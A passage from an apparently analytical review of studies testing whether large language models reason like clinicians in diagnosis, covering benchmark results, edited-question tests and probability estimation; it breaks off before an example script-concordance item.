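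Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients admitted by a Boston emergency department over two weeks, and analysed 76 cases. They gave o1 the text available at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text, and o1 and both physicians each listed up to five diagnoses. The table shows how often their lists included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

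| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At the first point, o1 got 51 patients right, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By the time of admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician. The graders did not know which lists came from a model, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell.

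This is good evidence that o1 could reach sound conclusions from untidy text about patients it had never encountered. Contamination is a very unlikely explanation. But the comparison is narrower than one between AI and emergency doctors. The two physicians were internists, and they never saw the patients. The researchers also point out that emergency decisions often concern how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, rather than the exact diagnosis.

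According to the preprint's methods, the records also included other clinicians' conclusions, with a presumptive diagnosis in the nurse's entry and the treating doctors' assessments and plans in the later text. The physicians had the same information, so the comparison is fair. But part of o1's 81.6% at admission may come from recognising a diagnosis that a clinician had already made. Testing o1 on records without those conclusions would show how well it diagnoses from the findings alone.

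The researchers reduced each response to a ranked list of disease names to hide which lists came from the model. The experiment on the most realistic cases therefore provides no evidence about the quality of the model's or the physicians' reasons.

The authors list further limits. They tested only text, although doctors also use what they see and hear. They covered six of the dozens of aspects of clinical reasoning, almost all in internal and emergency medicine. Several test sets contain cases that clinicians had tidied up for teaching, which may inflate a model's scores. The preprint called the results "superhuman", a word that does not appear in the published title or abstract.

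### Teaching a model to write like an expert

Much of the same research group tried to reproduce the expert's argument as well as the diagnosis. Their system, Dr. CaBot, reads a journal case and writes the discussion an invited expert would normally give (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*). The journal later published one of Dr. CaBot's discussions, the first AI diagnosis in the century-long series.

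Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not retrain a model. They gave OpenAI's o3 the following help:

1. A search program finds the two published cases most similar to the new one.
2. The model receives the experts' discussions of those two cases, with instructions to reproduce their style.
3. It makes up to 25 searches of 1.6 million research abstracts and writes a discussion with citations.

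The prompts also discouraged bullet points and concluding sections, which published discussions don't have. For the narrated video version, the researchers prompted the model to include "uh" and "um".

Five physicians then read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original expert, and tried to identify which was which. They correctly classified 16 of 62 texts (26%). They also rated the texts for 22 of the cases, still without knowing the source, and gave CaBot's higher marks for diagnosis quality, justification, citations and reader engagement.

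Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians could not distinguish CaBot's discussions from human ones. But people who can't tell two texts apart should be right about half the time, and these physicians were right far less often. They seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they assumed that the better discussion must be the human one. One of them praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and thought a physician had written like an AI. The 62 texts came in 31 pairs, so the sample is smaller than it looks, but a result this far below half is still unlikely to be chance.

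The experiment is an excellent test of imitation, and CaBot passed it. It gives little evidence about whether CaBot reasons, because a system could write this kind of discussion either by working from the findings to the diagnosis or by guessing a diagnosis early and then justifying it. CaBot's diagnoses are often right, which style alone can't explain, but early guesses can also be right.

One could learn more by giving CaBot a plausible but wrong diagnosis and asking it to write a discussion that leads to it. If physicians rated those discussions just as highly for justification, their ratings would measure how persuasive the text is.

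### A benchmark built from expert discussions

The same paper introduces CPC-Bench, a set of 47,648 questions from 7,102 journal cases, divided into ten tasks. On the text tasks, CaBot answered 81% correctly and o3 alone answered 76%. The gap was much larger in finding the published source of a medical claim, where CaBot scored 54% and o3 scored 27%, as expected given that CaBot can search.

One task scores reasoning directly. A language model breaks the expert's discussion into triples of a diagnosis, a piece of evidence, and whether the evidence counts for or against the diagnosis. In the headache case, one might be "migraine, fever, against". The language model then counts how many of the tested model's triples match the expert's. If the expert gives ten triples, the tested model gives eight, and six match, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. This checks the content of the reasons more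 closely than a general rating does. But a model could still produce "migraine, fever, against" because many textbooks say that fever counts against migraine, even if the fever didn't influence its ranking of the diagnoses.

Another task removes the normal findings, such as "no enlarged lymph nodes", which a doctor has to look for on purpose. Without them, the models put the correct diagnosis first only 2 to 3% less often. Doctors use normal findings to exclude diseases, so a model that reasoned this way should arguably become less accurate than that. But the abnormal findings in these dense cases may usually have been enough. Physicians did not attempt the shortened cases, so the result doesn't show that models neglect evidence that doctors would use.

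The models' training data are not public, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include some of the cases. They compared each model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff and found it similar. For the test with physicians, they used the most recent suitable cases. They also kept the abstract of the case being tested out of the search database, since a system that can search might otherwise find the answer there.

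The case description can also give away the answer. Later in the work, a version of CaBot based on the newer GPT-5.4 read referral letters for 72 patients with rare, undiagnosed conditions. It named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 cases (64%), but in only eight (31%) of 26 cases where the letter did not mention the diagnosis. Those letters may have described harder patients, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the mentions helped. Eight correct answers is still impressive for patients whom previous doctors had failed to diagnose. But the reference answers are less certain than those in the journal, because for 46 of the 72 patients they were suggestions from a review of the records.

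### When the reasons agree with the diagnosis

The most direct claim about the reasoning process comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, April 2026), which tested ten commercial models from late 2025 on 300 real cases of hospital inpatients in Johannesburg. The cases included notes, laboratory results and scans. Panels of two specialists wrote a reference diagnosis and their reasons for it. The models gave a diagnosis and a justification, and a "jury" of three language models scored both from 1 to 5.

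All ten models' diagnoses scored higher than those the ward doctors had recorded. GPT-5.1 did best, averaging 3.36 for diagnosis compared with 2.72 for the ward. Ward doctors work under time pressure and hadn't written down their reasons, so the models' reasoning scores couldn't be compared with a human score.

Bassett and colleagues then asked whether the models reason like physicians or only match patterns superficially. They say a full answer is beyond the scope of the paper. But the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and were always less than three points apart, which they conclude "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

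The conclusion doesn't follow. A program could find the most similar past patient, copy that patient's diagnosis, and add the textbook reasons for it. If it were right in 60 of 100 cases, it might score 5 for the diagnosis and 5 for the reasons in each of those. In the other 40, it would give good reasons for the wrong disease, which wouldn't match the panel's, and might score 2 for each. The correlation between the two scores would then be 1, although the program had only matched patterns and justified the result. The models in the study were asked to justify their diagnoses, so one would expect the two scores to agree whether or not the models reasoned their way to the diagnoses.

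The scoring makes agreement even more likely, because a wrong diagnosis also lowers the reasoning score. The paper defines that score as the extent to which the model's causal story and key evidence match the panel's. A model that reached a different diagnosis could hardly match the panel's story, however well it argued. Elsewhere the paper says that the jury could not see the panel's reasoning or the patient's data. If so, the jury could judge little except whether the model's reasons supported the reference diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis would still lower the score.

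The jury's figures suggest that its reasoning and diagnosis scores are not very distinct. Its reasoning scores correlated at 0.85 with its diagnosis scores, but only at 0.66 with the specialists' reasoning scores on the 300 responses that both graded. Some gap is normal, because scores from one grader usually agree better than scores from two. But if the reasoning score measured something separate from the diagnosis, one would hope it would correlate more strongly with the specialists' reasoning scores than with the jury's diagnosis scores.

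Human graders may also be lenient about reasoning when the diagnosis is right. In an example from the paper's appendix, a patient suddenly lost speech and movement on the right side. The specialists reasoned that the scan showed no bleeding, so a blocked artery was the likely cause. The model wrote that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage" and concluded that a blocked artery was most likely, but it never stated what the scan showed. The panel gave its reasoning 5 out of 5 despite this missing decisive step. We can't tell from one example how common this is.

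Other research gives reason for caution about automatic graders. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, describes a comparison in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped only a little. It recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion. Bassett and colleagues did this for each of their four scores, and the jury agreed with the original panels better than a second group of specialists did. That result supports the jury's consistency, but it doesn't show that either the jury or the specialists can judge reasoning independently of the answer.

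Another result from the study is more informative about how the models reach a diagnosis. The researchers first ran the cases with radiology reports that were mistakenly too blurred to read, although the scans were available. When they supplied readable reports, most models' overall scores rose, by as much as 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So most of the models relied partly on the radiologist's written interpretation. Doctors also rely on these reports, but the models' scores therefore reflect some reasoning that a human had already done.

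The reference diagnoses could also be wrong. Senior specialists reconsidered the 20 cases in which the models and the panel disagreed most, and judged that nine of the ten models had done better than the panel, one of them only barely. The specialists could see the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them. But if the panel was wrong in some of these cases, the jury had marked down sound reasoning because it didn't match the panel's incorrect diagnosis.

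### Similar cases and similar reasoning

If a model reasons with something like an expert's illness scripts, its explanations of similar cases should resemble each other. Nisarg Patel tested this in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (June 2026) with five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model explained 50 of the journal's cases under three prompts, for a total of 750 explanations.

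GPT-5.4 converted every explanation into a graph. The nodes are items such as findings and diagnoses, and the links record how they relate. In the headache case, "fever" might have a link marked "argues against" to "migraine" and another marked "supports" to "brain abscess". Patel sorted the cases into clusters by organ system and similarity, then scored how alike two graphs were:

S = 0.35M + 0.30D + 0.15F + 0.10Q + 0.10R

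M compares the graphs' patterns of links, and R compares the share of links that distinguish between diagnoses. D, F and Q measure how many diagnoses, findings and descriptive terms (such as "acute-onset") the graphs have in common.

The average similarity was 0.475 for cases in the same cluster and 0.472 for cases in different ones. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. When two models explained the same case, their graphs were about as similar when both were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484). The result was much the same for cases from before and after 2023, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

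These results suggest that accurate diagnosis does not require a consistent, expert-like way of reasoning. Bassett and colleagues found that a model's reasons fit its answer within a case, but Patel found almost no evidence that the reasons follow a reusable pattern across cases.

However, the measure is quite insensitive to medical content. Patel reports that M and R made up about 89% of the total score, and both were high for almost any pair of graphs. Overlap in diagnoses and findings contributed about 0.3%. When he measured content alone, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones for every model and prompt, but the scores were only 0.0021 for similar cases and 0.0006 for dissimilar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.0006 and 0.0014.

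Part of the problem is that two graphs can describe the same finding in different words, such as "stiff neck" and "neck rigidity". When a second model extracted graphs from the same explanations, the content overlap was only 0.125. If the overlap is that low for two graphs of the same text, the measure will probably miss most of what two explanations of different patients share. Patel tried matching findings more loosely, but this barely changed the result. He describes the study as evidence against detectable scripts rather than proof that none exist.

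It's also unclear how similar the explanations should have been. An illness script belongs to a particular disease, whereas some of the clusters cover a whole area, such as lung disease. The journal also chooses unusual cases. Diagnosing two patients with different rare lung diseases may require different arguments, so expert physicians might score no higher than the models. Patel had no group of clinicians to compare with, but the journal published an expert's discussion of each diagnostic case. Converting those discussions into graphs would provide a human baseline. If the experts' graphs clustered by type of case and the models' did not, the finding would be much stronger.

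When Patel prompted the models to summarize the problem, test the leading diagnosis and decide whether to defend or revise it, their explanations contained about a third more of the reasoning that separates one diagnosis from another, but the explanations of similar cases became no more alike. A prompt can thus make an explanation look more like careful clinical reasoning without making the model's approach more consistent, at least as far as these graphs can show.

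## Tests that change the question

A high score on complete cases doesn't show which parts of a case the model used, but changing the question can help show this. A model that reasons about the patient should give the same diagnosis if the headache case is reworded or the answer options are shuffled, because the medical facts are the same. If those facts change, for example because the woman's fever is removed, the diagnosis may need to change too. A model that recognises a familiar question, or reacts to one striking phrase, will sometimes change its diagnosis after a simple rewording and keep it after an important finding is removed.

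### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an edit that leaves the patient alone. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was really correct, which left 68 questions. In the example they print, the option they removed was "Reassurance". An invented item based on the headache case shows how the swap works:

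> A young woman has a fever and a severe one-sided headache. A scan shows a walled-off collection of fluid in her brain. What is the most likely diagnosis?

| Original options | Altered options |
|---|---|
| Migraine | Migraine |
| **Brain abscess** | **None of the other answers** |
| Cluster headache | Cluster headache |
| Tension headache | Tension headache |

In March and April 2025, the researchers gave both versions of the 68 questions to six models and asked them to reason step by step.

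| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the least accuracy. The paper's text and table differ on which drops belong to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so the order of those three is uncertain. The printed confidence intervals correspond to 74 questions, not 68. Neither discrepancy changes the main result that every model lost accuracy.

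Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both versions of a question, because both require the same clinical reasoning. They take a drop in performance on the changed version as a sign of pattern matching.

### Whether anyone would find it harder

Students also do worse on such questions, which weakens this argument. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average exam scores fell about 20 points, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "None of the above" was the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost less than those students did, and the other four models lost more. The comparison is rough because the exams were different. Bedi and colleagues didn't have physicians or students answer their 68 questions, so we can't tell how much of each drop is peculiar to models.

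A test-taker may have a good reason to avoid "None of the other answers". Examiners nearly always list the right answer, so leaving out a diagnosis is evidence against it. Suppose a student who hasn't seen the scan thinks an abscess is 70% likely and migraine 25%, then finds that abscess isn't among the options. If one question in ten leaves out the right answer, abscess now has a weight of 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 and migraine 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so migraine is the better choice. A student who was 97% sure of abscess should still pick "None of the other answers". The swap therefore partly measures how sure the test-taker was beforehand.

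Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and most of them lost 30–50% of their score when "None of the above" was the correct answer. When it replaced a wrong option, the models did about as well as usual, so the difficulty came from having to reject every other option, not from the phrase itself. Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on questions of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the improvement evidently came from choosing "None of the above" more often, but average accuracy over both kinds of question still rose by about 10 points. Since practice with the format helped this much, the original difficulty probably wasn't entirely due to weak reasoning.

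One of Bedi and colleagues' results does support a milder version of their conclusion. The models' scores fell much less in mathematics, where a solver can work out the answer before looking at the options. A model that first settled on "brain abscess" and then looked for it should likewise have had little trouble with the altered question. The large drops suggest that many models were comparing the options and choosing the best fit, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) had already proposed. People also use this shortcut in exams. Asking the 68 questions without options would show whether it hides an ability to diagnose, as it would in a model that writes "brain abscess" when given no options but picks migraine from the altered list.

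### Questions with a familiar wrong answer

For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a habit that worked on earlier problems stops someone from solving a new one.

Some of the 100 questions combine a strong cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. One describes a patient on a blood thinner, which commonly suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Other questions describe a case that seems to call for immediate treatment when the right response is to find out more, an option that 53 of the questions offer. A third kind gives a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and a reason that threshold doesn't apply. The researchers kept only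 questions that at least two of three physicians thought fair for a new medical graduate.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. In answer to a question about taking blood pressure from an amputated limb, o1 wrote that it can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

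Kim and colleagues also measured the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and checking how often the answers agreed. They scored this confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 14 times out of 15, its confidence is 0.93 and the penalty is about 0.87. By this measure, even the best four models were overconfident, and smaller ones were worse. But the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, and at that setting a model might repeat an answer almost every time even if its probability is only slightly higher than that of the alternatives. Agreement therefore probably overstates the models' confidence.

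Most of the physicians were wrong on 20 of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues say that flawed questions would have made the model's answers inconsistent. Ambiguous questions would, but a mistake in the answer key could easily produce consistent errors, with the physicians and the model agreeing on an answer that the key marks wrong. The researchers inspected the eight questions and found no systematic flaw.

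They acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice, and they designed the questions around a weakness they expected in language models. The physicians' lead is therefore a poor guide to how the two would compare on ordinary patients. The lead also disappeared when Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, gave the same questions to newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% and OpenAI's o3 scored 68%. The comparison rests on 100 questions and five physicians, so o3 and the physicians are effectively level and Gemini's lead is only suggestive.

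Kim and colleagues had suggested that the models' architecture and training might make them this inflexible. Later language models improved rapidly, which makes such a fixed limit less likely. The questions are public, so memorisation could have helped, but when Merenda and colleagues asked models to complete the second half of each question, they found little sign that the models had memorised the text. This check can miss a model that has memorised the answer but not the wording.

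### Seventy-seven models on three benchmarks

Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models in all, from 1 billion parameters up to the largest commercial ones of mid-2025. They chose three benchmarks, each aimed at a different part of medical problem-solving:

| Benchmark | Skill it targets | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentsBench | Advanced knowledge and reasoning in several steps | 862 hard questions from existing datasets |
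| MedARC-QA (Kim and colleagues' questions) | Resisting a familiar but wrong answer | 100 |
| MetaMedQA | Recognising what one doesn't know | 100, including fictional conditions and questions with missing information |

Many models scored below random guessing on parts of MedAgentsBench, partly because its developers kept only questions that fewer than half of the systems they tried had answered correctly. Such questions tend to have an attractive wrong option, which models choose more often than a random guesser would. Llama 3.3 70B got 81% of Bedi and colleagues' ordinary MedQA questions right, but only 16% of the MedQA questions in MedAgentsBench. Merenda and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so some models that reason at length may have reached the limit before answering.

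Comparisons between models are more useful than the raw scores:

| Model | Hard MedQA | MedARC-QA | MetaMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.0% | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7% | 27.3% | 11.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 29.3% | 15.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 50.7% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.0% | 24.0% | 16.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 32.7% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
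| OpenAI o3 | 78.0% | 68.0% | 64.0% |

Model size alone had mixed effects. The 70-billion-parameter Llama chose the familiar wrong answers less often than the smaller one, but it did no better on hard MedQA or MetaMedQA. The larger HuatuoGPT-o1 beat the smaller one on all three tests. Merenda and colleagues conclude that size helps most when developers combine it with training in medicine and reasoning.

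HuatuoGPT-o1 8B is a medically trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The training raised its score on hard MedQA questions by about 12 points and lowered its score on MedARC-QA by the same amount. Learning from many thousands of exam questions may have strengthened the habits that Kim and colleagues' questions exploit. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, improved on all three benchmarks, so the pattern isn't universal. But *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a benchmark meant to resemble real clinical work, where several medically tuned models, including a smaller MedGemma, scored below their base models despite having gained on exams.

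Merenda and colleagues also sorted 150 questions by the reasoning they require and found that models were weakest at induction, which means drawing a general conclusion from particular observations. However, all 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on a research abstract. The models may simply be bad at guessing whether researchers would answer "yes" or "maybe".

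### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model may fail an altered question because it lacks a fact or because it doesn't use a fact it has. In August 2025, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas tried to distinguish these causes in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They wrote 40 short items, ten for each of four kinds of inference. Each item pairs a premise with a statement, which the model must label as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it or left open ("neutral"). Separate true-or-false questions test the model on the relevant rule.

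In one item, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement to be judged is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. In the rule check, models reliably answered "true" when asked whether this dose is contraindicated because her kidney disease greatly raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Yet one response to the main item overlooked this danger and gave "neutral" instead of the answer key's "contradiction".

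The researchers tested six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with and without instructions to reason step by step. These are averages over all of them:

| Kind of inference | Applying the rule | Knowing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial shows that a drug works | 46% | 93% |
| Whether drug, dose and patient fit together | 5% | 96% |
| Whether the evidence supports a stated diagnosis | 24% | 93% |
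| Which risk matters most, or what remains possible | 9% | 86% |

The paper reports overall scores of 25% for applying rules and 91.8% for knowing them, though its detailed results for applying them average about 21%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it.

Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so a model that scores 5% is consistently choosing a label that the answer key rejects. That label is sometimes defensible. The paper defines a contradiction as two claims that can't both be true in any situation. Metformin might well lower this woman's blood sugar while also endangering her, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer. Another item reports that 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a cream, with no comparison group. It then states that the cream speeds healing. The paper's discussion treats "neutral"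 as the right answer, but its template labels such statements as contradictions.

The instructions may also have widened the gap. The rule check's prompt includes an instruction to use established medical knowledge, but the main task's prompt omits it and doesn't define the three labels. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored lowest on the rule check but highest on the risk items, at about 26%, which looks more like guessing than better reasoning.

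In one of the less excusable mistakes, a woman has fever, pain in her side and painful urination, and her urine grows *E. coli*, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. The question was whether she has a urinary infection. One response described this as reasonable given the objective evidence, but the answer was "contradiction" because the physician disagreed. A model trained to predict what doctors write could easily learn to favor the doctor's conclusion over the findings, and doing so here produced a clinical error.

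People may also show a gap between knowing a rule and applying it. In the rule check, the model has to agree with a stated rule, whereas in the main item it has to recognize that the rule is relevant. Medical students presumably find the second task harder too, but Jullien and colleagues report no human scores.

### Changing the finding that decides the case

The most direct test changes the decisive findings and keeps the rest of the case. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. A language model rewrote the findings that separate the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became correct. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid.

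The main score, the bias trap rate, measures how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the same diagnosis after the case is changed. If a model diagnoses 80 of 100 original cases correctly and repeats its diagnosis in 20 of the altered versions of those 80, its rate is 25%. The paper reports that leading models were accurate on the original cases but had high trap rates. GPT-5, released in August 2025, overlooked the decisive finding in over 35% of its errors. In other errors, it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little, or explained it away and kept its original diagnosis.

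The researchers accepted a pair only if at least two of three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. So models could often recognise the right answer when asked to check it, which resembles the gap Jullien and colleagues describe. However, GPT-5 may have disagreed with the other two models on some of the pairs it later got wrong. The researchers also selected cases where the source data gave the two diagnoses almost the same probability, so some of the original diagnoses may have been close calls.

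### What has changed with newer models

Newer models have clearly improved on fixed exam questions. According to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA and beat GPT-4o by 26 points on the reasoning questions of MedXpertQA, one of the sources of MedAgentsBench. The gap between physicians and the best models on Kim and colleagues' questions had closed by mid-2025. Progress is less clear on questions edited so that the answer should change.

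*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) includes a test that reverses the comparisons in an industrial maintenance rule, for example from "above" to "below", so that the original repair no longer follows and "None of the above" becomes correct. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, chose the original repair 63% of the time and "None of the above" only 21% of the time. As in Bedi and colleagues' experiment, the model must reject every listed action, so some of the failures may come from the answer format.

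*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) avoids that complication by asking an ordinary question and then its negation. The models often repeated their first answer, even though the negated question called for a different one. None of the questions was medical. Given these results and GPT-5's errors on altered cases, it is unsafe to assume that a model with a high exam score in 2026 will respond to a changed finding.

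### What a failure or a pass would show

A failure on a sound question shows that the model did not give the changed detail enough weight in that case and format. It doesn't show that the model never reasons, because doctors fail in the same way when the memory of a recent patient leads them to the wrong diagnosis. The failure is evidence of a weakness particular to models only if clinicians pass the same test.

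A test that uses only one kind of edit can produce a misleading pass. Suppose each of 100 headache cases has two edited versions, one with harmless rewording and one in which a decisive finding is altered so that the correct diagnosis changes. A model that diagnoses every original correctly and never changes its answer would score 100 on the rewordings and 0 on the altered findings. A model that gets both versions right must be responding to the finding, and in that sense is using it as evidence. It might still be applying a memorised rule, but so might an experienced doctor. Choosing the right diagnosis also doesn't show that a model knows how much a finding should count, which script concordance tests examine. Nor does it show that the change appears in the model's reasoning trace, so a test of that must check the trace after each edit as well.

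Passing a published test is less informative once developers can train on it. After some practice, Llama 3 8B chose "None of the above" more often, including when that answer was wrong. A pass would be more convincing if the developers had never seen the edits and a clinician had identified the edited findings as decisive before any model answered.

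## Tests that reveal the evidence in stages

An edited question can show whether a finding changes a model's diagnosis, but not whether it changes the model's confidence by the right amount. Doctors learn the findings gradually, and have to decide how much weight to give each one and what to look for next. Researchers have tested both skills by giving models the evidence in stages.

### How far a result should move a diagnosis

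Bayes' rule is the standard for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a positive test result it is:

P(disease | positive) = (sensitivity × prior) / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

The prior is the probability of the disease before the test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

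Suppose 10% of patients with headache and fever have a brain abscess, and a blood test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% (these numbers are invented). Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have an abscess and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without one, 180 also test positive. So only 90 of the 270 positive results, or 33%, come from patients with an abscess. Of the 730 who test negative, 10, or about 1.4%, have an abscess.

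The rule is easier to apply in stages with odds. A positive result is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, a number called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 4.5 to 9, which is again 33%. If a second test of the same quality is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A finding that is equally common with and without the disease has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

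Few doctors do this arithmetic, although *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* calls them "natural Bayesians". *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods Using Learning by Concept* reviews literature in which doctors who are asked for numerical estimates tend to adjust them too little or get them wrong. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites an experiment in which the format of the test information changed how often clinicians' estimates were successful, from 8% with sensitivity and specificity to 34% with likelihood ratios and 73% with a graph.

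A doctor or a model can start from the wrong prior or revise a reasonable prior by the wrong amount. Bayes' rule helps to separate these two mistakes. Only the second is a mistake in weighing the new evidence, and the final probability alone doesn't show which one occurred.

### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), subtitled "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", warns against reading a language model's confidence in a diagnosis directly from the probabilities it calculates for every next word.

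Imagine 100 patients with identical notes, of whom 70 have migraine and 30 have a brain abscess. Every doctor who completes the sentence "The most likely diagnosis is" correctly writes "migraine". A model that predicts these doctors perfectly gives the word "migraine" a probability of nearly 100%, although the probability of the disease is 70%. Conversely, if doctors divide their answers between the synonyms "brain abscess", "cerebral abscess" and "intracranial abscess", each phrase gets only part of the disease's probability.

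Researchers can instead ask the model for a percentage. If it writes "70%", that is its stated probability of the disease, which is different from its next-word probability of writing "70" instead of "60" or "80". The stated number may be better suited to clinical use, but it is still text, and a model could produce it by copying the round numbers that doctors tend to write. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in another way, by how often a model repeats the same answer.

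Researchers can check whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. They ask separately for the probability of disease before a test, the test's sensitivity and specificity, and the probability after the result, then calculate whether the last number follows from the others. This works even when nobody knows the true probability of the disease.

### Estimates before and after a test

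The main comparison with clinicians dates from December 2023. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* gave five cases to GPT-4 100 times and compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians. These are the median estimates for the case of suspected pneumonia:

| | Reference range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
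| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |

After a negative result, GPT-4 came much closer to the right answer than the clinicians did because two errors partly cancelled out. Its starting estimate was too high, and it then revised too strongly. If we take the middle of each reference range, a negative result should multiply the odds of pneumonia by about 0.34. GPT-4's medians imply a factor of about 0.13 and the clinicians' a factor of 0.25, which suggests that GPT-4 did not use the evidence better. If GPT-4 had revised its starting estimate of 72% by the reference factor, it would have answered about 46%.

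The estimates after a positive result give the same impression. A positive result should multiply the odds by about 2.5, but the median estimates imply a factor of roughly 7.4 for GPT-4 and 4.8 for the clinicians. This is only one case, and group medians are a crude guide to how individuals revised their estimates, but the comparison gives no reason to think that GPT-4 weighed the test better than the clinicians did.

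Across all five cases, GPT-4 had a lower average error than the clinicians both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, similar in two and less accurate in one. Much of its advantage probably came from its answers varying less. In a case of bacteria in the urine without symptoms, the clinicians' median estimate before testing was 20%, closer to the reference of roughly 0.5% than GPT-4's median of 26%. GPT-4 still had the lower average error because many clinicians gave far higher estimates.

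A patient who sees one doctor would benefit from that consistency, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, because a program that answered 26% for every patient would be perfectly consistent. Brodeur and colleagues found that the later o1-preview did only slightly better than GPT-4 overall.

### Judging the effect of one finding

Script concordance tests avoid exact percentages. Each question gives a vignette, a hypothesis and one new piece of information, and asks how the information changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. Answers usually run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Here is an invented item:

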